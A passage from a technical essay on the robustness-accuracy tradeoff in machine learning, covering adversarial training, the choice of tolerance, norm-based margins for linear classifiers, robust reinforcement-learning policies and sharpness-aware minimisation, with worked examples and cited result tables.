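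*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to limited data combined with implicit bias. Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₃, and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1) with the answer 1. The shortest weight vector that fits it is (0, 0, 1). Adding a second correct example, (1, 1, 0) with the answer 1, changes the shortest vector to (0.5, 0.5, 1), which wrongly gives x₂ some influence. If x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. The correct example increases the error because it doesn't determine how to divide the weight between x₁ and x₂, and the preference for short weights divides it equally. Robust training adds altered examples with correct labels, so it can have the same effect.

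The cost of robustness varies widely between tasks and attacks:

| Task and attack | Ordinary training: accuracy without / with attack | Robust training: accuracy without / with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), pixels changed by up to 0.1 | 99.5% / 86.0% | 99.6% / 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, images rotated and shifted | 94.6% / 0.2% | 95.0% / 73.9% |
| Selected ImageNet classes, pixels changed by up to 0.005 | 93.5% / 7.9% | 92.3% / 79.9% |
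| CIFAR-10, pixels changed by up to 0.031, extra unlabelled images | 95.2% / 0.8% | 91.8% / 58.5% |
| CIFAR-10, pixels changed by up to 0.031 | 93.8% / 0.0% | 84.5% / 48.6% |

The rows with rotations and with extra images come from Raghunathan and colleagues, and the others from Yang and colleagues, who used TRADES. All these methods use a weighted sum or a min-max objective, so none solved the bi-level problem, but their results still show what solving it could find. For rotated images, there is a far more robust model that loses no accuracy, and ordinary training does not find it. These methods found no such model for small pixel changes on CIFAR-10.

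Raghunathan and colleagues argue that a robust near-optimal model must exist, because people classify images accurately and are not affected by pixel changes they cannot notice. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier countered this argument by pointing out that people do worse than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models rely on fragile features that people ignore.

The question is still open. UK AISI cite the harm adversarial training does to ordinary capability as one reason to look for alternatives, and reinforcement learning has a similar tension. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) traces the conflict to shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training environment but not elsewhere. It proposes favouring features that cause the label, because these remain predictive when the environment changes. But if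 a shortcut improves accuracy on the training distribution, a model that ignores it may not count as near-optimal when the tolerance is small.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) points out that if noise changes models' answers more than half the time, a more accurate model can do worse on noisy inputs than a less accurate one. Suppose there are two classes and noise reverses 70% of a model's answers, right and wrong alike. A model with 90% accuracy then drops to 34%, while one with 60% accuracy drops only to 46%, because it has more mistakes for the noise to correct. This effect does not carry over to worst-case attacks, because an attacker would leave the mistakes alone.

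### How large should the tolerance be?

The tolerance ε limits training loss, but users care about accuracy on new inputs. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network lost almost no accuracy on the training images but a good deal on the test images, so a small ε alone doesn't guarantee a small loss of test accuracy. A developer can decide how much validation accuracy to give up, then reduce ε until the selected model stays within that limit. The final measurement needs a separate test set, because selection on the validation set makes the chosen model look better than it is.

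The acceptable loss of accuracy should be at least as large as the measurement error. If a model's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy on n random examples has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). At 95% accuracy, this is about 0.22 percentage points on 10,000 examples and 0.69 points on 1,000. If a robust model were rejected for scoring 0.1 points lower, the difference would often be due to chance.

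The floor is lower when two similar models are evaluated on the same test set, because only the examples that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference in their accuracy. If these make up a share s of the n test examples, the standard error of the difference is about √(s/n). Two models with 95% accuracy and independent mistakes have s = 9.5%, which gives a standard error of 0.31 points on 10,000 examples. If s is only 1%, it is 0.1 points.

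D'Amour and colleagues made a comparable check on their copies. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images varied no more between copies than we would expect by chance, but accuracy on ObjectNet varied significantly more. The copies therefore differed in robustness but not detectably in ordinary accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues also suggest a way to check whether a set of candidates is too broad. If the more robust candidates are also consistently more accurate, the set mixes good models with worse ones, and the tolerance should be smaller.

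The ceiling depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. Yang and colleagues point out that most inputs to a practical system are ordinary. A self-driving car, for example, will rarely meet an altered street sign. In the last row of the table, robust training lowers accuracy by 9.35 points on ordinary images and raises it by 48.6 points on attacked ones. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust network makes fewer mistakes only when more than about 16% of inputs are attacks. If a mistake under attack is 100 times as harmful, the threshold drops to about 0.2%. For the selected ImageNet classes, the threshold is 1.6% even when all mistakes are equally harmful.

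### When no robust model lies within the tolerance

The bi-level problem has a solution even when every candidate is fragile. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, for example, every candidate is fragile if the developer insists on 99% accuracy. The developer therefore has to check the selected model's value on the robustness criterion.

If the selected model is too fragile, it helps to check whether a more robust one could exist. When two examples with different labels are closer together than twice the attacker's budget, an attacker can move both to the midpoint, where no classifier can label both correctly. If many examples have such neighbours, better optimisation will not help. The developer can instead accept lower accuracy, defend against a smaller attack, or collect inputs that separate the classes better.

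Sometimes relying on a fragile feature improves accuracy on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, so the most accurate model had to use it. The remedy in such cases is to change the training data, because every near-optimal model would depend on the fragile feature.

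Without an obstacle of this kind, a robust model may exist even if a search fails to find one. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.9 points. When they added 500,000 unlabelled images and used an ordinarily trained model to label them, the drop shrank to 3.4 points and accuracy under attack rose from 45.8% to 58.5%. A developer who allowed a drop of at most four points would have rejected the first model and accepted the second.

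## Which criterion protects against altered inputs?

The tolerance determines which models are admissible, but the developer still needs a criterion to choose among them. When an attacker alters the inputs of a linear classifier, the norm that limits the attacker's changes determines the right criterion exactly. Deep networks and policies that act on false observations usually require an approximate criterion, and a poor approximation can select the wrong model.

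### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. Its answer is +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the score. Suppose that it trains on the hinge loss, which is the average over the examples of

max(0, 1 − y(w·x))

An example adds nothing to this loss if y(w·x) ≥ 1, meaning the score has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. If some w satisfies this condition on every example, the minimisers are exactly the weights that do.

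An attacker who adds δ to an input changes the score by w·δ. Hölder's inequality limits this change:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q ‖δ‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For every w, some δ reaches this limit. If y(w·x) = 1, the attacker can therefore bring the score to zero with a change of size 1/‖w‖q, and no smaller change will do. This is the robust radius at x. The norm with exponent q is called the dual of the norm with exponent p, and the upper-level problem is to minimise it:

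minimise ‖w‖q subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 on every example

At the solution, at least one example has y(w·x) = 1, since otherwise smaller weights would also satisfy the constraints. That example has the smallest radius, so minimising the norm makes the smallest radius as large as possible. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, call the solution a maximally robust classifier and credit the result to Ben-Tal and colleagues. This classifier solves an exact bi-level problem, because the only candidates are classifiers that already fit the data.

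For example, suppose that the data are (3, 4) with the label +1 and (−3, −4) with the label −1. Both examples give the same condition, 3w₁ + 4w₂ ≥ 1. The best weights depend on the attack:

- An ℓ2 attack has p = 2. This norm is its own dual, and the shortest w that meets the condition is (0.12, 0.16).
- An ℓ∞ attack has p = ∞. The dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. A unit of w₂ adds 4 to the score and a unit of w₁ adds only 3, so the best choice is (0, 0.25).
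- An ℓ1 attack limits the sum of the absolute changes. The dual norm is the largest absolute weight, which is smallest when both weights are equal, at (1/7, 1/7).

| Weights | Radius under ℓ2 | Radius under ℓ∞ | Radius under ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.12, 0.16), chosen against ℓ2 | **5** | 3.57 | 6.25 |
| (0, 0.25), chosen against ℓ∞ | 4 | **4** | 4 |
| (1/7, 1/7), chosen against ℓ1 | 4.95 | 3.5 | **7** |

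Each choice is best only against its own attack. The largest radii, 5, 4 and 7, are each half the distance between the two examples in the corresponding norm, the most any classifier could achieve.

The differences are modest with two inputs but can be large with many. Suppose the positive example has one input equal to 1 and 10,000 inputs equal to 0.1, and the negative example is again its mirror image. The weights chosen against ℓ2 fail when every input can change by about 0.1. The weights chosen against ℓ∞ use only the first input and withstand changes of up to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that this kind of failure occurs because an ℓ∞ attacker can change every input in the harmful direction, and the many small effects can add up to more than the margin.

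As in the two-weight model, the norm is a reliable criterion only at exact minimisers. With a tolerance of 0.01 on the hinge loss, the smallest ℓ2 norm belongs to (0.1188, 0.1584), and 1/‖w‖ rises from 5 to 5.05. But the score at (3, 4) falls to 0.99, so the true radius is still 5. Minimising the norm used the whole tolerance to scale down the weights, which does not move the boundary between the classes. A developer who allows a tolerance should therefore use the radius itself, the smallest value of y(w·x)/‖w‖q over the examples.

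### How the training algorithm affects the choice

Sometimes the developer can solve the linear problem just by choosing the right training algorithm. If we replace the hinge loss with the exponential loss, the loss on the two examples is exp(−(3w₁ + 4w₂)), and the direction of steepest descent is always (3, 4). If the weights start at zero, gradient descent therefore moves in the direction of (0.12, 0.16). Sign gradient descent changes every weight by the same amount, so it moves in the direction of (1/7, 1/7). Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope, which is always w₂, so it moves in the direction of (0, 0.25).

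The three algorithms thus find the best classifiers against ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks respectively. Faghri and colleagues show that this holds for any data that a linear classifier can separate, from any starting point, if the steps are small enough. When the algorithm's implicit bias matches the threat model, training also solves the upper-level problem without extra computation.

The arrangement of the weights also affects which attacks a model resists. A linear convolutional network slides a small set of weights along its input but still computes a linear function. Faghri and colleagues show that gradient descent on such a network favours resistance to attacks with limited frequency components, whereas on an ordinary linear classifier it favours resistance to ℓ2 attacks.

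*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) shows that even when training includes attacks, a mismatch between the implicit bias and the threat model can make a model do worse on new data. In its image-classification experiments with deep networks, the choice of algorithm mattered more as the attacks grew larger.

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) shows that when gradient descent trains a linear classifier on a min-max objective, with inputs under ℓ∞ attack, the weights converge to a direction that depends on the attack budget c used in training. For the two examples above, this direction is (3 − c, 4 − c) when c is below 3. A budget of 2 gives (1, 2), which has an ℓ∞ radius of 3.67. Training reaches the best possible radius of 4 only if the budget is at least 3.

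Faghri and colleagues regard the need to choose a budget as the main drawback of the min-max objective. Even when the budget is set to the largest that any model can withstand, the objective may not select that model, because it averages the loss over examples. Suppose there are ten examples and the loss is logistic, log(1 + exp(−y × score)). Under attack, one model has a y × score of 0.1 on every example, so it makes no mistakes, and its average loss is 0.64. Another has −1 on one example and 5 on the other nine. It gets one example wrong, but its average loss is only 0.14, so it does better on the min-max objective. The bi-level problem for the maximally robust classifier would exclude the second model if the mistake also occurred without an attack, and would otherwise rank it lower because its smallest radius is below the budget.

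### What replaces the norm in deep networks

A linear classifier's score has the same slope everywhere, so a single norm describes its response to every small change, but a deep network's slope varies with the input. We can bound the radius with a Lipschitz constant K, a number such that changing the input by δ never changes the score by more than K‖δ‖. If the correct label leads by a margin m, no change smaller than m/K can alter the answer. For a linear classifier, the smallest valid K is ‖w‖q.

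The region over which we calculate K can change which model we choose. We return to the two networks that Vardi and colleagues used to illustrate fragility, with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 examples. Both have a margin of 1 on every example. The table compares three estimates of their ℓ2 radius with the true value. We treat the slope of a unit at its switching point as zero, as common training software does.

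| How the radius is calculated | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| From the slope at the example | 50 | 100 |
| From the steepest slope anywhere | 0.5 | 1 |
| From the steepest slope within 50 of the example | 50 | 1 |
| True radius | 50 | 1.4 |

The first two estimates wrongly rate the fragile network as more robust. The slope at the example doesn't account for the thousands of units that a tiny change would turn on. The steepest slope anywhere occurs at inputs where all the units are on, and in the robust network an attacker would need a very large change to reach them. Only the local Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope in a region around the example, ranks the networks correctly. But calculating it for a large network takes a lot of computation, because the steepest slope could be anywhere in that region.

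**Adversarial loss** is the highest loss that any change within the budget can cause. Developers usually estimate it with an attack such as projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and brings it back within the budget if it leaves. The true worst-case loss may be higher than the attack finds. In the fragile network, an attack that started exactly at an example would follow the misleading slope and need a change of 100. If it started from a slightly randomised copy, about half of the opposing units would already be on, and it would find a much smaller change.

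The loss may also be a poor guide for the attacker. Suppose a model chooses among three classes. For one altered image, it gives the correct class a probability of 40% and the others 30% each, so its answer is right, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.92. For another, it gives the correct class 45% and one wrong class 50%, so its answer is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises the loss would choose the first image and miss the error. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, argues that adversarial training should be a non-zero-sum game, in which the attacker's objective is not simply the opposite of the learner's.

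Robey also treats robust training as a constrained problem with a trade-off parameter ρ. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with networks of two sizes, increasing ρ lowered accuracy on ordinary images and raised it on attacked ones. Increasing the tolerance in the relaxed bi-level problem would have the same effect.

**Certified bounds** put an upper limit on the damage an attack can do. Interval bound propagation, for example, starts with the range of values that each input could take under attack and calculates the range that each layer could produce. If the bottom of the correct class's score range is above the top of every other class's range, no permitted attack can succeed. The ranges can be much too wide because the method ignores how the values of different units depend on each other. If two units both copy an input that lies between −0.1 and 0.1, their difference is always zero, but the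 method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. A model may therefore fail certification even though no attack on it would work.

Randomised smoothing, which combines the model's answers on many noisy copies of the input, can also provide a guarantee. Another option is to build a network whose structure limits its Lipschitz constant everywhere. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026) cites uses of both techniques in reinforcement learning.

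Unlike the dual norm, none of these substitutes is exact. The linear problem also has a convex criterion and a convex set of candidates, so standard methods can find its best solution, but there is no such guarantee for a deep network. A developer can still be certain that one network is more robust than another at a given input if its certified radius is larger than the size of a successful attack on the other. When the certificates are too loose to show this, the comparison depends on how good the attacks are.

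Each of these criteria also requires a way to measure how much an input has changed. Measuring this is harder for text than for images, and researchers commonly test language models with jailbreak prompts instead.

### Policies that act on noisy observations

A policy may have to act on false observations from a faulty sensor or an attacker, like the glucose readings in the insulin example.

Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues state the relaxed bi-level problem for such policies in *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2024). They began an earlier version, *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022), by warning that robustness "may not be desirable at any price". The tolerance in their problem limits in advance how much performance a policy may give up for robustness.

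They describe the disturbance by a noise kernel T, where T(y | x) is the probability that the agent observes y when the true state is x. If π(y, u) is the probability that the policy chooses action u on observing y, the agent's actual behaviour in state x is a mixture:

⟨π, T⟩(x, u) = Σ_y T(y | x) π(y, u)

Suppose a policy always goes left in one state and right in another, and the sensor confuses the two states 10% of the time. In the first state, the agent then goes left 90% of the time and right 10%.

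Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy, the total reward with later rewards counting for less. The robustness regret is the return that the policy loses because of the noise:

ρ(π, T) = J(π) − J(⟨π, T⟩)

The problem is to minimise this regret among the policies whose return without noise is within ε of the best possible. Here, the training loss is −J and the upper-level criterion U is the regret.

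Regret measures a drop in return, so minimising it can select a policy whose return is lower even without noise. Suppose ε is 0.1 and one policy earns 1.00 without noise and 0.85 with it, while another earns 0.90 and 0.80. The second has the lower regret, 0.10 against 0.15, even though it earns less in both conditions. The tolerance limits this problem because it ensures that the selected policy's return under noise is at most ε below that of any other admissible policy. A developer who cares about performance under noise could avoid the problem by using J(⟨π, T⟩) as the criterion.

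### Robustness without knowing the noise

Jarne Ornia and colleagues call a policy maximally robust if noise does not lower its return. The simplest example is a constant policy, which chooses its actions with the same probabilities whatever it observes. No false observation can affect it, but it is usually a bad policy, like the classifier that labels every number A.

Constant policies are among the fixed points of the noise, which are the policies whose behaviour the noise does not change. Every fixed point is maximally robust. A policy is also maximally robust if acting on a noisy observation once, and on correct observations afterwards, never lowers its expected return. Noise may change the actions of such a policy, as long as the new actions are equally good.

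The developer usually doesn't know the real noise T, so Jarne Ornia and colleagues train with artificial noise T̃ whose only fixed points are the constant policies. Uniform or Gaussian noise added to the observations meets this condition. Constant policies are fixed points of every kind of noise, so moving a policy towards the fixed points of T̃ also moves it towards some fixed points of T.

In practice, the method minimises the squared difference between the policy's action probabilities and their average over noisy observations, rather than the regret itself. States that the policy visits often get more weight. Each training step draws a noisy observation y of the true state x and moves the probabilities for x closer to those for y. A multiplier increases the weight on the return when the return falls more than ε below the best value found, and reduces that weight when the return is above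 this threshold.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a policy is at least as close to the fixed points of T as it is to the constant policies. But if a task requires different actions in different states, every near-optimal policy may be far from constant, and the theorem guarantees little about robustness to unknown noise. The method can still help in such tasks by making the policy respond similarly to nearby observations.

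The combined method comes with a convergence theorem. If the underlying algorithm converges when optimising the return alone and the agent keeps visiting every state, the combined method converges to a policy that optimises the robustness objective while keeping its return within ε of the best. If the underlying algorithm finds only a local optimum, the combined method's result is also only locally optimal. The proof assumes the policy is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, but the experiments used neural networks.

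One step of the proof also does not hold in general. It assumes that if every stationary point of each objective is a global optimum, the same is true of any weighted combination. But adding two functions that each have one peak can produce a function with two peaks and a stationary point in the dip between them. The theorem therefore needs a further condition to rule out convergence to a poor stationary point.

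### Results against noise and against an adversary

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested their method, Lexicographically Robust Policy Gradient (LRPG), in three small grid worlds. In LavaGap and LavaCrossing, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. In DynamicObstacles, it has to avoid moving objects. The researchers compared LRPG with PPO, a standard algorithm for training policies, and with SA-PPO, which optimises a weighted sum of PPO's objective and a penalty for changes in behaviour under attack.

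The researchers aimed to give up about one per cent of the return. The paper prints the tolerance as 0.99 times the best return, which would permit almost any policy, but says the purpose is to deviate "as little as possible" from the primary objective. For each method, they trained ten agents and reported the median agent's average return over 50 runs.

| Environment and test | PPO | LRPG, trained with uniform noise | LRPG, trained with Gaussian noise | SA-PPO |
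|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap, no noise | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LavaGap, uniform noise | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| LavaGap, adversary | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| LavaCrossing, no noise | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| LavaCrossing, uniform noise | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| LavaCrossing, adversary | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| DynamicObstacles, no noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
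| DynamicObstacles, uniform noise | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| DynamicObstacles, adversary | −0.49 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

LRPG did better than SA-PPO against uniform noise in every environment and lost little or no return when there was no noise. The ranking was the same under Gaussian noise, but the differences were smaller. SA-PPO was best in all three environments against an adversary that chose the false observations, although its lead in DynamicObstacles was small compared with the variation between runs. As with the linear classifiers, each method did best against the kind of disturbance it had trained for.

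The benefit also depends on the underlying algorithm. When Jarne Ornia and colleagues applied LRPG to A2C, another standard method, the return in LavaCrossing rose from 0.66 to 0.78 under uniform noise but stayed close to zero under the adversary.

Another criterion, closer to the regret, penalises a change in behaviour only if it alters the expected return, whether up or down. With A2C in DynamicObstacles, it raised the return under uniform noise from 0.27 to 0.56, compared with 0.45 for the better of the two versions based on action probabilities. In the two lava environments, it was no better than the better of those versions. The convergence theorem does not cover this criterion.

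### Why training can miss a policy that is both optimal and robust

When an attacker chooses the observations, a policy that is both optimal and robust may not exist. If two states require different actions and the attacker can make one look like the other, no policy can always act correctly. A 2024 framework avoids this conflict by allowing only false observations that leave the optimal action unchanged. This restriction guarantees, almost by definition, that an optimal policy acts correctly despite the attack, so the exact bi-level problem has a fully robust solution.

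Li and colleagues ask why training doesn't find such a policy. They compare standard training, which maximises the ordinary return, with adversarial training, which maximises the return under the strongest attacker (a min-max objective). Under their restriction, both objectives have the same best policy. But the training algorithms are only guaranteed to approach a stationary policy, one that no small adjustment appears to improve. The two objectives have different stationary policies.

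A task with two states and two actions illustrates this. In the poor state, action 1 carries a penalty of 0.45 and has a 30% chance of leading to the good state, while action 2 carries a penalty of only 0.1 but almost never leads there. In the good state, both actions give a reward of 0.5. Action 1 keeps the agent there 80% of the time, and action 2 nearly always returns it to the poor state. The attacker can make either state look like the other.

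The best policy always takes action 1 and has an average value of 1.03. It ignores the observation, so the attacker can't affect it. Always taking action 2 is equally robust but has a value of −0.65.

Standard training can escape from the bad policy by first learning to take action 1 in the good state, which raises the value to 0.22. But this policy acts differently in the two states, so the attacker can swap the observations and turn it into the worst policy, with a value of −2.09. Adversarial training therefore avoids this route. The other way out is to make action 1 gradually more likely in both states together, but then the value falls to about −0.93 before it rises. Adversarial training can therefore get stuck at the bad policy, and Li and colleagues found that about a third of the starting policies ended there.

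### Experiments with simulated robots

To test the same tension in larger tasks, Li and colleagues trained policies for four simulated robots, which earn reward mainly by moving forward. They used PPO for standard training and built their adversarial methods on it. They trained 17 agents per method and tested the median agent without an attack and under six attacks, two of which train a separate adversary against the finished policy. Each cell of the table gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under any attack.

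| Robot | Standard | Adversarial | SA-PPO | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Standard training produced policies that earned high returns but failed badly under attack. Adversarial training prevented the worst failures but lowered the ordinary return by 32% to 72%. On Humanoid, a harder task with 348 numbers in each observation, adversarial training gave a return of 551, compared with 5,227 for standard training.

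Li and colleagues propose BARPO (Bilevel Adversarially Robust Policy Optimization) as a remedy. Its attacker looks for the false observation that most changes the policy's action probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, instead of the one that most lowers the return. The policy then trains to earn a high return under that attack. This attack can lower the return no more than the strongest attack does, so the objective is never lower than in adversarial training, and the valleys between good policies tend to be shallower.

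In the two-state task, this attacker swaps the observations whenever the policy treats them differently, even when the swap helps the agent. Training can then move away from the bad policy by learning how to act on swapped observations, and can eventually reach the best one. But under the same objective, the worst policy has a value of 0.22, compared with −2.09 without an attack. The version of BARPO in the table adds the ordinary return to the objective to guard against this kind of error.

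BARPO is a general bi-level problem because its lower-level variable is the attack. It does not select among near-optimal policies and has no explicit tolerance for lost return. Adding the ordinary return also makes its training objective a weighted sum.

Without the added ordinary return, BARPO's returns without an attack were 75% to 156% higher than those of adversarial training, depending on the robot, and its lowest returns under attack were 4% to 209% higher. Adding the ordinary return raised the returns without an attack on all four robots but reduced the lowest return under attack from 3,473 to 2,699 on Walker2d and from 3,337 to 3,181 on HalfCheetah. On every robot, the full version's lowest return was still higher than those of standard PPO and the three earlier robust methods that Li and colleagues tested. But its lead over SA-PPO on Hopper was only 54 points, and returns varied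 widely between episodes. On HalfCheetah, the lowest return of 3,181 had a standard deviation of 1,593. Training took about twice as long as standard PPO.

These experiments show that much of the return lost in adversarial training was avoidable. On Hopper and Humanoid, BARPO achieved a higher return than standard training even without an attack, so standard training had not found the best policy either. The experiments do not establish that a policy can be both optimal and robust in the robot tasks. The best movement generally changes a little with every change in the robot's position, so even a small false reading can alter the optimal action, a case the theory excludes.

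Li and colleagues also varied κ, the weight on the robust part of the objective. The policies that they obtained let us see what a tolerance would select:

| Robot | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.3 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,151 / 959 | 3,684 / 1,340 | 3,636 / 1,083 |
| Walker2d | 4,672 / 1,615 | 4,732 / 2,669 | 4,401 / 3,254 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,133 / 749 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 3,843 / 3,436 |
| Ant | 5,596 / 439 | 5,557 / 1,413 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

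(The paper gives both 2,669 and 2,699 for the same Walker2d policy.)

On Ant, a developer willing to give up 1% of the highest return in the table could choose κ = 0.3 and more than triple the lowest return under attack. A tolerance of 11% would allow κ = 1, whose lowest return is double that of κ = 0.3. On HalfCheetah, a 1% tolerance would admit only the fragile policy, while 6% would admit one whose lowest return is over four times as high. The effect of the weight κ on ordinary return also varies by robot. Raising κ from 0.1 to 1 lowers ordinary return by 10% on Ant and 25% on HalfCheetah, but raises it on Hopper.

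## Which criterion protects against altered weights?

When an attacker edits the weights instead of the inputs, the criterion has to account for the models that the attacker could reach from θ. If the change is small and bounded, the curvature of the training loss around θ is a good indicator of robustness. It is less reliable against fine-tuning, which can move the weights much further from θ.

### Sharpness

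Suppose an attacker can add any change δ of length at most ρ to the weights. If δ is small, the loss becomes approximately

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here ∇L is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. At a minimiser the gradient is zero, so only the last term can raise the loss. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. The most harmful change goes in the direction with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and raises the loss by about

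½ρ²λ₁

This rise is the sharpness of the minimiser. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses the same approximation to relate the worst loss near a minimum to the Hessian.

For the two-weight model, we now call the weights a and b and use half the squared error, which keeps the formulas simple:

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

At any point with ab = 1, the eigenvalues of the Hessian are a² + b² and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve of minimisers, in which the loss does not rise. With ρ = 0.1, the loss can rise by about 0.01 at (1, 1) and by about 0.50 at (10, 0.1). The exact bi-level solutions are therefore still (1, 1) and (−1, −1) when sharpness is the upper-level criterion.

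Away from the exact minimisers, the gradient can contribute as much as ρ‖∇L‖ to the rise in loss. The eigenvalue omits this contribution, which is why minimising a² + b² with a tolerance gave a poor result earlier. A developer who allows a tolerance should instead use the highest loss within distance ρ as the criterion.

### What the attacker can change

The ranking of the two models reverses if the attacker can change only a. The model multiplies any change in a by b, so the loss rises by ½ρ²b². The increase is 0.005 at (1, 1) and 0.00005 at (10, 0.1). We can make b as small as we like by moving further along the curve, so the exact bi-level problem no longer has a solution unless the developer also limits the size of the weights.

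Other kinds of change lead to other criteria. The table gives the approximate rise in loss at a minimiser with positive weights when ρ = 0.1.

| Change to the weights | Rise in loss | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction, length up to ρ | ½ρ²(a² + b²) | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Only a, by up to ρ | ½ρ²b² | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Each weight, by up to ρ | ½ρ²(a + b)² | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Random direction, length ρ (average rise) | ¼ρ²(a² + b²) | 0.005 | 0.25 |
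| Each weight, by up to 10% of its size | 2ρ² | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Developers often round a model's weights to save memory, a step known as quantisation. If the permitted values are 0.2 apart, rounding changes each weight by at most 0.1, so the possible changes fill a box instead of a ball. In a model with D weights, a corner of this box is √D times as far from the centre as the middle of a face, so tiny errors in individual weights can add up to a large distance.

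Rounding isn't chosen to maximize the loss, though, so it may never produce the worst corner of the box. The permitted values include 1 and 10 but not 0.1, which has to become 0 or 0.2. Rounding therefore leaves (1, 1) unchanged and gives (10, 0.1) a loss of 0.5. A developer who knows the rounding rule can round each candidate and measure its loss. The box is useful when the rule is unknown, for example because other people will compress the model after release.

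Some number formats space their values in proportion to size, so larger weights have larger rounding errors. The last row of the table covers this case, in which all minimisers of the two-weight model are equally robust.

Adding random noise of length ρ to the weights raises the loss on average by ½ρ² times the mean of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Suppose a model has a million weights, and the Hessian has one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest zero. With ρ = 0.1, the worst change raises the loss by 0.5, but a random change raises it by only 0.0000005 on average. Passing a test with random noise is therefore very weak evidence that a model would withstand a deliberate attack.

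The two criteria can also rank models differently. Suppose one model has three non-zero eigenvalues, all equal to 4, and another model of the same size has only one, equal to 9. The first model is better against the worst change, while the second is better against random noise.

The mean takes much less computation. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) explains that researchers often use the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, because they can estimate it efficiently, whereas finding the largest eigenvalue takes a lot of computation. At a minimiser no eigenvalue is negative, so the largest one cannot exceed the trace.

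### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed the best-known method for finding flat minimisers. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) uses a min-max objective:

minimise max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ)

Foret and colleagues also add a penalty on large weights. Finding the exact worst δ at every step would take too long, so each update uses an approximation:

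1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current weights θ, on a small batch of examples.
2. Move a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at this new point.
4. Return to θ and take an ordinary descent step, but with the second gradient.

Each update needs two gradients, so it costs about twice as much as an ordinary one.

For example, suppose the two-weight model is at (10, 0.11), just off the curve of minimisers. With ρ = 0.1, SAM computes its second gradient at about (10.001, 0.21), where the gradient is (0.23, 11), compared with (0.011, 1.0) at the original point. With a step size of 0.001, SAM's first step therefore lowers a about 21 times as much as a gradient descent step would. Later steps jump back and forth across the curve, but a keeps falling by about 0.0001 per step on average, and the weights drift towards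 (1, 1).

Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, prove that SAM behaves like this in general when ρ and the step size are small enough. They assume that the minimisers form a smooth surface and that the largest eigenvalue is always distinct from the second largest. If every step uses all the training examples, SAM first follows the ordinary path to the surface, then moves along the surface in the direction that lowers λ₁ fastest. In effect, SAM solves the lower-level problem and then improves the upper-level criterion among that problem's solutions, although it may reach only a local optimum.

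The second stage is much slower than the first. With step size h, the first takes on the order of ln(1/ρ)/h steps and the second on the order of 1/(hρ²), so a developer who stops once the training loss is low may miss most of the benefit.

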